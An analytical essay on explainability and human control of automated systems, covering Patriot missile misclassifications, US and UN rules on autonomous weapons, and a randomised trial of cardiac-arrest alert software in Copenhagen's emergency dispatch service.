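Suppose the display at the battery that shot down the Tornado had included reasons with its classification: "Anti-radiation missile: descending towards you, no IFF reply." The crew could have read this in about three seconds. The explanation would have been faithful, but it would probably have made them more confident in the wrong classification, because both reasons were true.

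A better message would have included another possibility that fitted the evidence: "Could also be a friendly aircraft landing with failed IFF. Second code not loaded." The crew could have read and understood that if they had a minute to decide, but with less than 10 seconds they would have had little time to act on it. Bertuccelli's rough timeline allows an officer 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, check the predicted impact point and identify the target, so reading an explanation would take time from those tasks.

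Even with a full minute, the crew had no quick way to ask anyone else. They could have waited, and according to the Ministry of Defence summary, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting too long could have killed them. A crew can't work out a safe delay during an attack, so engineers and commanders would have had to calculate it beforehand.

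In the F/A-18 case, Riggs describes a tab, one button press away, that showed whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The battery's missiles launched before anyone could check it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display also labelled the second F/A-18 a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time to examine the data, and they held fire despite orders to launch. The comparison suggests that time mattered more than access to the information. However, it depends on unnamed sources, and if the battery that fired was following a false track, the recorded speed might have looked like a missile's anyway.

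Crews can learn the error rate before an engagement, so knowing it takes no time during one. The day after White's death, the same battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while its link to headquarters was down. The crew had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Holding fire was a sensible response to 15 simultaneous labels, but a crew that had stopped believing any label might also have ignored a real missile.

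Tighter firing rules would probably have done most to save the Tornado. Commanders could have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and stopped a battery without codes or a data link from firing at such targets on its own authority. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Preventing the F/A-18 shootdown would instead have required making sure that preparing a launcher could not also fire it.

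Very strict rules have drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it also faced no more ballistic missiles. Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, because approval often takes longer than the time crews have to respond to a missile.

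The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. For roughly 20 years, federal law had required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, a condition similar to one in later US policy on autonomous weapons. In Hawley's experience, officials often considered this requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

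### What carries over to machine learning

Because Patriot used programmed criteria, investigators could identify them, judge them too broad and recommend narrower ones. If a neural network had made the same mistake, engineers would have had no list of criteria to correct. They could have retrained it, but would then have needed to test it again for new mistakes. Some faults were still hard to diagnose despite the programmed rules. The false tracks baffled soldiers even with the manufacturer's staff working alongside them.

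A crew with seconds to decide whether to trust a symbol would face much the same problem with either kind of software. The arithmetic of 41,000 flights and nine missiles also applies to both. According to Hawley, developers were already proposing more artificial intelligence to fix Patriot's misclassifications. A learned classifier might well make fewer, but its crews would still need to know how often its labels were wrong in the airspace they were defending. An error rate measured on a test range with few friendly aircraft could badly mislead them.

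## Autonomous weapons: what the rules ask about explanation

The law of armed conflict requires people to judge an attack before they launch it, so they must be able to foresee what the weapon will do. No rule in that law requires the weapon to be explainable. Governments disagree about whether foreseeing a weapon's effects is enough when it chooses its own targets, or whether somebody must also be able to explain its choices. The US military added an explainability requirement to its policy in 2023. Countries meeting at the United Nations put a similar requirement into a draft text, took it out, restored it and removed it again in September 2026.

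### What the law requires people to foresee

Suppose a commander wants to send an armed drone to search a valley for rocket launchers and attack any it finds. The principle of distinction allows the commander to attack military targets but not civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander must also take feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake.

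With an ordinary missile, the commander can apply these principles to the place it is aimed at. Nobody knows the drone's exact target at launch, so the commander has to forecast which vehicles will be in the valley, how often the drone will mistake a lorry for a launcher, and who might be near a real launcher when the drone fires.

Lawyers have to make a similar forecast years earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to review each new weapon and decide whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. Because nobody yet knows where or against whom the weapon will be used, the reviewer depends on engineers' evidence about how it would behave in situations they have not tested. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

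The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) connects this duty to explanation in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The law already bans indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC argues that two provisions in the United Nations draft put this ban into practice. One prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The other requires autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The argument is clearest for predictability. A weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain might still be predictable after enough testing, so the requirement that it be explainable needs a separate argument.

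### The US directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must give both kinds appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant ...".

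Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he notes that the explainability clause was new in the 2023 version. He links it to the rise since 2012 of deep neural networks, which often have transparency problems.

The clause applies to technologies and data sources and does not mention individual decisions. An engineer who could describe how a network was trained, and on which images, might satisfy it without being able to say why the drone targeted a particular lorry. What counts as "appropriate" sensibly depends on how serious an unintended attack or outside interference would be, but the directive sets no threshold. The list of points that senior officials must verify before they approve a weapon does not include explainability. It does include consistency with the department's AI principles, one of which calls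 for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology.

The requirements for operators' displays and controls are more concrete. They must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The pilots of the 737 MAX lacked much of this information about MCAS. But a display could meet all these requirements without explaining why the system selected a target. It could also still label a friendly aircraft as a missile, as Patriot did in 2003.

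The directive covers testing in much more detail. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. Scharre points out that the 2012 version said these measures would "ensure" such results, whereas the new one says they will "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because tests can guarantee little about rare failures.

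Developers must also show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is harder with a neural network than with written rules like Patriot's, because retraining can introduce new faults. The directive requires tests to confirm that changes have not weakened critical safety features. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ so much from the approved version that the approval no longer covers it. With an opaque network, engineers may be unable to tell how much its behaviour has changed until they have repeated the tests, so it is hard to correct the weapon both quickly and thoroughly.

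Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons, a category that seems to include Patriot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The explainability clause and the testing duties still apply in both cases.

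Software that recommends targets may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because that is increasingly where the decision to strike is made.

### A rewrite, a Senate bill and the British rules

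On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS, the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A drone that operators can watch and recall is controllable even if nobody knows why it chose its target, so the Pentagon could follow the memorandum and still weaken the explainability clause.

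The deadline was 3 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, so it was still unclear whether the clause would remain.

Congress may require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June with this requirement. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. Liang calls its prospects uncertain, and the House version is less specific.

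A drone can easily store the images it received, but it is less obvious what a record of a neural network's "logic" would contain. Investigators could do little with a printout of every weight, or with a written explanation that might not reflect how the network reached its decision. But with the stored images and the exact version of the network, they could rerun the decision and test what would have changed it.

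The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers military AI, not only weapons. It puts into practice principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways for them to do so. Because it includes outputs, this principle comes closer than the American clause to requiring an account of what a system did in a particular case. But it leaves just as much room for argument about who is relevant and how much understanding is appropriate.

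### The United Nations draft

The international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument", a list of points a future agreement might contain. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists five versions between December 2025 and September 2026.

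An early version of the expert group's draft said that states should ensure the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer contained this sentence. It instead prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. States were to restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. A weapon was not to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use. The only wording close to explainability was a recommendation that states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

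Explainability returned in the draft of July 2026, which the ICRC describes as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate and function. When the experts met at the end of August, they disagreed about what these words meant. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records several positions:

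- Peru and Mexico supported the terms. Peru said they were key to compliance with the law of armed conflict.
- Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because the terms have separate technical meanings and what matters is whether they inform human judgement.
- Ukraine said that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon, so requiring one was common sense.
- Britain wanted systems to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using them, but proposed dropping "traceable". In technical usage, the British delegate said, traceability means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, which is close to explainability anyway.

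Britain's proposal would have merged two useful requirements, keeping records and explaining decisions. An army could keep perfect records of which data and software version led to a strike and still be unable to explain the strike.

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see these terms as agreed parts of the law of armed conflict or share an interpretation of them. The US delegate said the text must state legal principles accurately and make clear when something was not a legal principle. This is a fair objection to presenting explainability as existing law. It is a less convincing reason to leave explainability out of a list of recommended measures, because several delegations stressed that the document was not a treaty.

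Explainability had already become less prominent in that draft. According to the United Nations transcript, Chile objected in the afternoon session that explainability was no longer on a par with "predictable, reliable and traceable". Peru listed those three terms among the provisions it valued, but not explainability.

The experts adopted their report the next day, after US and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it, mostly out of public view. IANS, summarising the Washington Post, reports that the two delegations removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. It adds, citing Human Rights Watch, that the final text also dropped explainability and traceability. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

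The remaining requirement about understanding is weaker. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair telling a later meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". The December text had called for states to ensure, through testing and training, that these effects "are understood". The chair changed the wording because understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording is easier to satisfy, since a detailed manual can make a weapon understandable even if the operator has never read it.

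| Text | On explanation | On foreseeing effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Defense directive, 2023 | Technologies and data sources "explainable by relevant personnel" | Weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions |
| Early United Nations text | Effects "explainable to those responsible for their use" | Effects "adequately predictable" |
| GGE on LAWS text, December 2025 | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | Effects that people can anticipate and limit |
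| United Nations draft, July 2026 | Operation and functioning explainable and traceable | Operation predictable and reliable; effects that people can anticipate and limit |
| Report adopted in September 2026 | Explainability and traceability removed | "Predictable" and "reliable" removed; use and effects that people can understand |

The American directive applies these words to the technology, the early United Nations text to the weapon's effects, and the July draft to how the weapon works. "Explainable effects" is an odd phrase because it could mean no more than that someone can say what a strike destroyed and why the explosion spread as it did. The July wording was clearer and would have been harder for an opaque weapon to satisfy.

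### What the adopted report leaves open

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an international lawyer's analysis, notes that the components no longer have to be "functionally integrated", as they did in earlier drafts. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a distant launcher fire, and the combination may change for the next target. Sensors and software that are not themselves weapons might therefore need an Article 36 review, because they could contribute to an attack.

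This makes foresight harder. A lawyer can review a missile and its guidance system together, but not every combination that a network might form later. If the network can combine any one of 20 sensors with any one of 5 analysis programs and any one of 10 launchers, there are 1,000 possible weapons. Testers could check each component alone, but they would miss faults that arise only in combination, such as one program misreading the output of one type of sensor.

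States also disagree about what the report obliges them to do. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, declared that the text creates no new legal obligations and that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its existing ones. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. On that reading, a state can keep a weapon's workings hidden from every other government, so that only it can check whether the weapon's behaviour is explainable or even predictable.

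Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Member states had to decide in November whether to start negotiations. Løvold, who supports a treaty, gives a critical account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

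Explainability could return in the next round, but any one country could block it again. For now, any explainability requirement a weapon designer has to meet will most likely come from national policy.

### Does control depend on explanation?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Nathan Wood (2024) argues that explainability matters less for deployed weapons than many people suppose. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and most of those that do use fairly simple AI that engineers can already explain. When a weapon's AI is opaque, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design the weapon and diagnose its faults. The soldiers who use it benefit more from learning to work well with it. An explanation might even make them less careful, because they may assume an explainable weapon is unlikely to make mistakes.

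In a statement to the expert group, Human Rights Watch asked for the early sentence on explainability to be restored. It called the four qualities in that sentence "essential to ensuring human control over the use of force is meaningful". On this view, a person who switches on a weapon without understanding what it will do has not really controlled the attack, even if they were free to leave it off.

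The two positions are closer than they first appear. Wood accepts that explainability is valuable in design, and Human Rights Watch asked for effects to be explainable to the people responsible, who include commanders as well as the soldier at the controls. Much of the Human Rights Watch argument is about predictability, which Wood has no reason to reject. The statement groups the four qualities together without arguing separately for explainability. A commander who knew that a drone would attack only rocket launchers, with one error in 10,000, would have a good deal of control without knowing how it recognised them.

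Wood's claim that most military AI is simple will probably become less true over time. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, although nobody has yet fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission on its own. According to IANS, the Washington Post reported that an Anthropic chatbot helped US forces find nearly 1,000 targets within 24 hours of the start of the war with Iran. The language models behind chatbots are among the hardest systems to explain. Wood's point about who benefits from an explanation is more likely to hold up, because it does not depend on how common opaque AI is.

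### Can foreseeing effects replace explaining decisions?

Suppose tests show that the drone in the valley mistakenly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees. The commander can use that figure without knowing why the mistakes happen:

| Place | Civilian vehicles seen | Chance of at least one mistaken attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain track | 5 | 0.5% |
| Village road | 50 | 5% |
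| Main road | 500 | 39% |

If the launchers threaten a town, the commander might accept the risk on the mountain track but not on the main road. Limits on the drone reduce the possible harm further. With a single missile, it can make at most one mistaken attack, whatever its neural network does. The December text's limits on area, duration and number of attacks work the same way, as does a guard that keeps a delivery drone inside its airspace.

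Limiting the types of target also makes effects easier to foresee. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one once they get off. A tank is far less likely to change its status between the commander's decision and the strike. The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a weapon would have to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering.

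For the decision to launch, then, a good forecast and firm limits can serve most of the purposes of an explanation. The law refers to expected harm and anticipated advantage, which are both forecasts. But the forecast is reliable only if the error rate it is based on is accurate.

Suppose the network has learned to recognise launchers by the long tubes on their roofs. It attacks every civilian vehicle with pipes on its roof and no other civilian vehicles. In the test area, one civilian vehicle in 1,000 carried pipes, so the measured error rate was 0.1%. The valley is being rebuilt after shelling, and one civilian vehicle in 20 there carries pipes, so the true error rate is 5%, 50 times what the commander was told. On the village road, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 92% instead of 5%.

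More testing in the original area would not have helped, since the figure of one in 1,000 was correct there. A test with builders' vans would have exposed the fault without any explanation, but someone would have had to think of running it. A faithful explanation of a few decisions could have shown that the network was responding to the roof, and testers would then have known to try pipes, ladders and timber. This supports Wood's view that explanations are most useful to developers. Explanations given to developers also help a commander who never sees them, because they make the commander's forecast more reliable.

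An enemy can cause the same problem deliberately, for instance by hiding the tubes on real launchers or fixing pipes to civilian lorries. Directive 3000.09 requires testing against such countermeasures, but testers can only include the ones they think of.

Forecasts help less after something has gone wrong. Suppose the drone destroys a civilian van among the first 50 civilian vehicles it sees. If the error rate is one in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance of at least one such mistake by then. The commander has reason to doubt the figure but cannot be sure it is wrong. Grounding every drone might leave the town exposed to rockets, while continuing might kill more builders. If investigators can rerun the recorded images with the pipes edited out, and the network then ignores the van, they can find the cause within hours. Without traceability, they might not have the images or know which version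 of the network was running.

Forecasts are also a poor substitute when a person has to approve each target. An officer who knows that one recommendation in 20 is wrong still cannot tell which one. The officer needs either a faithful reason for this recommendation or an independent way to check it, such as fresh pictures from another aircraft. Both take time. If a military reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single team would have 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour. An explanation might be useful in half an hour, but with only 86 seconds the officer would probably have to accept most recommendations unchecked. The evidence for the system's safety would then have to come from its tested error rate and the limits on its use.

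## Emergency dispatch: cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An ambulance dispatcher can have even less time to judge a computer's output than an officer approving targets. Once a heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation, so emergency services aim to detect an arrest within the first minute of a call. Copenhagen's emergency service tested software that alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests but gave no reasons. The software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, yet in a randomised trial its alerts made little difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised. The lack of reasons may partly explain this result, but other causes are at least as plausible, given the trial's figures.

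### How the system worked

The service covers 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. When they recognise a cardiac arrest, they send an ambulance and a doctor and tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Only about 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, so each of the roughly 65 dispatchers gets 10 to 20 such calls a year. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an ethical assessment of the AI system, reports that dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

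Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, a researcher at the service, led a team that worked with a start-up company on software to catch more of them. It handled each call as follows:

1. A neural network for speech recognition turned the conversation into text.
2. A second model, the classifier, used the text so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest, and updated the estimate every second.
3. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

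The dispatcher could act on the alert or ignore it. The system never displayed a message ruling out cardiac arrest, so no message could lead a dispatcher to dismiss a correct suspicion.

The company trained the software on recordings from 2014. An early version used background sounds as well as words, because people in cardiac arrest often gasp in a distinctive way called agonal breathing. But passing buses and scraping chairs set off false alerts, so the developers made the final version use only words.

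In an example Blomberg gave the assessors, the probability rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, rises again if the caller mentions blue lips, and the two together trigger an alert. This is plausible, but nobody had shown that the classifier actually worked this way. Zicari and colleagues report that there was no explanation of how the system made its predictions. The company also kept the details secret, and the dispatchers' training consisted of hour-long sessions at four staff meetings and a month's pilot. Disclosure and better training would have reduced some of this opacity, but not the part caused by the complexity of the networks.

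### How well the software detected arrests

Blomberg's team first ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of them for cardiac arrests, and published the results in 2019. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then tested the same software on 169,049 live calls, 1,110 of them for arrests, and reported the results in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021).

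| Measure | Software, 2014 calls | Dispatchers, 2014 calls | Software, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity: share of arrests detected | 84.1% | About 74% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity: share of other calls correctly left alone | 97.3% | Just under 99% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value: share of alarms that were right | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |
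| False alarms for each true one | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Time to recognition | 44 s (median) | 54 s (median) | 83 s (mean) | 103 s (mean) |

The dispatchers' sensitivity and specificity for 2014 are estimates. The trial paper gives a gap in recognition of 10 percentage points between software and dispatchers, which puts the dispatchers' sensitivity at about 74%. Their specificity follows from that sensitivity and the predictive value. The times for live calls come only from confirmed arrests for which dispatchers saw an alert.

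Cardiac arrests are so rare that most of the software's alerts are false, even with a specificity of 97.3%. In the 2014 recordings, it detected about 770 of the 918 arrests but also raised an alert on 2.7% of the other 107,689 calls, or about 2,900. Patriot's missile labels were unreliable for the same reason, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

The software performed about as well on live calls as on the old recordings, which is reassuring, since learned systems often do worse in use than in development. But it missed more arrests when the caller was not with the patient, spoke with a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish. The speech recogniser treated all speech as Danish, whereas some of the dispatchers could switch to English or German.

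### The randomised trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly assigned the call to the intervention group, where the dispatcher saw the alert, or the control group, where the software recorded the alert without displaying it. Of the 5,242 calls assigned, the researchers excluded false alerts and calls where an alert could have made little difference, such as those in which somebody had already started CPR, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

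Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), and dispatchers who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of calls without one, again not a statistically significant difference.

The alerts may still have helped. By a standard calculation, the figures are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8. Even if the alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-three chance of failing to detect it. The trial also measured recognition, not survival. Blomberg's team told the assessors that a survival study would have needed several cities or about eight years.

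The service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results appeared in January 2021. Zicari and colleagues noted that the study of old recordings had been promising but the trial found no benefit. They also thought the software was very likely a medical device, although it had no European certification as one.

### Why correct alerts changed so little

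Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap they had found in the old recordings. But the control group recognised 90.5% of arrests without alerts, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 points.

Recognition was that high because the trial included only calls in which the conversation had given the software enough evidence for an alert, and the dispatcher had heard the same conversation. Across all live calls, dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of arrests. According to Zicari and colleagues, the dispatchers and the software tended to miss the same patients, though the software missed fewer. A dispatcher who suspects an arrest also asks questions that make the call sound more like one, which may trigger the alert. In many calls, dispatchers were probably already working out that the patient was in arrest when the alert appeared.

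Still, the dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. One possible explanation is false alarms. Of the 2,581 alerts the intervention group received, 2,122 were false. On average, each of the 65 dispatchers received about 40 alerts over 16 months, 33 of them false. Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because they see too many warnings. Two or three alerts a month seem too few to exhaust anyone, but they are enough for a dispatcher to learn that alerts are usually wrong, and seven true ones in 16 months give little chance to learn when they are right.

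Alerts were even less likely to be right when they contradicted the dispatcher's judgement; in those cases they were correct about once in 30 times. Across both groups, following every alert would have caught 54 arrests that dispatchers missed, but it would also have upgraded the response to 1,519 calls that were not cardiac arrests and for which dispatchers had sent less than the full response. The estimate is rough because the researchers had excluded some confirmed arrests from the 54.

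That doesn't justify ignoring the alerts, because missing an arrest is much worse than responding to a false alarm. The 1,519 extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, with about 28 more ambulances sent for each additional arrest recognised. Zicari and colleagues point out that more people may die if dispatchers can ignore alerts than if they must obey them. Their argument is stronger because the software only adds suspicions, so dispatchers would still respond to the arrests they recognise by themselves. But each full response occupies a doctor and an ambulance that somebody else may need. The service could decide whether dispatchers must obey alerts using error rates and a count of its spare ambulances, without knowing why the software raised any particular alert.

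Timing limited the benefit too. In the intervention group, alerts appeared an average of 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. That is long enough to matter in a cardiac arrest, but it leaves little time to notice an alert, think about it and change course. In the control group, dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 22 seconds after the hidden alert, so showing the alert saved about two seconds. In some calls, though, the software was minutes ahead, and a dispatcher who heeded the alert could have gained most in those calls.

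The argument that the missing reasons were to blame rests mainly on the ethical assessment. Zicari and colleagues say that the lack of transparency, together with dispatchers' limited training, "may have contributed" to their lack of trust. They also say that dispatchers may not have noticed the alert, or may have seen the system as a way to expose their failures, and that these possibilities would need to be checked. The assessors used anonymised trial data to confirm the trial's results, but could not tell from the data what dispatchers were thinking. The assessment was also less independent than its description of the team suggests. Blomberg and Christensen, who ran the trial, are among its authors, and the paper describes it as a self-assessment conducted jointly with them.

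Blomberg and colleagues say that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that, in hindsight, the team should have given dispatchers more education. They say developers should make the alerts more specific, and they call for more confidence in the model, which either explanations or a better record might provide. They do not single out the alerts' lack of explanations. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses Copenhagen as its example of a system that lacks explanations. That is a fair description of the software, but the trial compared unexplained alerts with no alerts, so it cannot show what effect explained alerts would have had.

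### When a reason would help

Suppose a woman who has found her father collapsed tells the dispatcher that he is breathing and makes a snoring noise now and then. The dispatcher hears "breathing" and is reassured. If an alert then appears with the words "snoring noise now and then" beneath it, the dispatcher may realise that this is agonal breathing, which callers often mistake for normal breathing. Such alerts are usually wrong, but the quoted words give the dispatcher something specific to check with one question.

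A different reason, such as "unconscious, blue lips", might not help, because it would repeat what the dispatcher had just heard and could be equally true of someone who was choking or having a seizure. Reasons help a dispatcher separate true alerts from false ones only if they tend to differ between the two. Otherwise they may make every alert more persuasive, much as a list of true reasons could have made the Patriot crew more confident that the Tornado was a missile.

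Displaying the transcript could also expose speech recognition errors. A dispatcher who saw that the software had turned an English caller's words into meaningless Danish would know to disregard the alert. But reasons attached to alerts cannot help when the software misses an arrest, because no alert appears.

Dispatchers could also check an alert without knowing what had triggered it. Zicari and colleagues report that they were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. According to the trial paper, however, a dispatcher who accepted the alert was to send help immediately. Repeating the two questions takes a few seconds and does almost no harm when the alert is false. If dispatchers had repeated them after every alert, they might have caught some of the 22 missed arrests.

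### A trial that would isolate the effect of reasons

To test whether reasons matter, researchers would have to keep the software, the threshold and the timing of the alert the same, and change only what appears on the screen. One group of dispatchers would see a plain alert, a second would also see the caller's words that contributed most to it, and a third would see the alert with a standard reminder of about the same length as those words, such as "Ask again about breathing". Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether dispatchers had responded to the reasons or just to a bigger message that prompted them to check. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviews 32 studies of what helps or hinders dispatchers in recognising an arrest, and its findings could guide the wording.

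Researchers running a trial of explanations would have to count false alerts as well as true ones. Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts from their main comparison, which made sense for measuring recognition. Without false alerts, however, researchers testing explanations could not tell whether dispatchers had become better at judging alerts or had started to believe all of them. The most informative calls would be those in which the dispatcher had not yet suspected an arrest when the alert appeared.

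Each dispatcher would also need to stay in one group. In Copenhagen the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and applied this to other calls. Explanations would make this problem worse, because a dispatcher who has learned from them what usually triggers an alert can use that knowledge when a later alert comes without an explanation.

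Such a trial would be slow. If reasons reduced the share of missed arrests from 7% to 4%, researchers would need about 900 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and somewhat more if calls to the same dispatcher tend to have similar outcomes. The Copenhagen trial collected about 41 usable arrests a month, so three groups would take five and a half years, though several cities could share the work. A cheaper start would be to use a simulator to play dispatchers recordings of arrests that dispatchers had missed, mixed with false alerts. But they would know they were being tested and would probably be more alert to cardiac arrests than at the end of a night shift.

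### Language models and the newer evidence

A large language model that processes the whole conversation could add a sentence to the alert explaining why it flagged the call, suggest the next question and perhaps handle more languages than the Copenhagen software did. But the explanation might not describe what actually triggered the alert. It would be safer to quote the caller's exact words, because the dispatcher has just heard them and can judge whether they suggest cardiac arrest, even if the model flagged the call for other reasons.

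Research on call handling has not kept pace with the models. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, included 59 studies, but only three concerned recognising arrests or activating the emergency response, two of them by Blomberg and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a separate review from November 2025, describes "clear potential" for machine learning in emergency calls and cites the study of the 2014 recordings. That study did show potential, but little of it reached patients in the later trial. An emergency service that buys a language model today because of its accuracy on recorded calls would be relying on the kind of evidence Copenhagen had before its trial.

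### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists some of these, including AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a separate section to this entry. A cardiac arrest alert classifies a call, so the Copenhagen software appears to fall within the entry. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it would not cover a system like Patriot.

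Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy and known limitations. The article does not clearly require a reason with every alert. A company might comply by telling dispatchers that about one alert in six is right and that the software misses more arrests when callers speak a foreign language. Copenhagen's dispatchers could have used that information, and providing it would have cost far less than making the network explainable.

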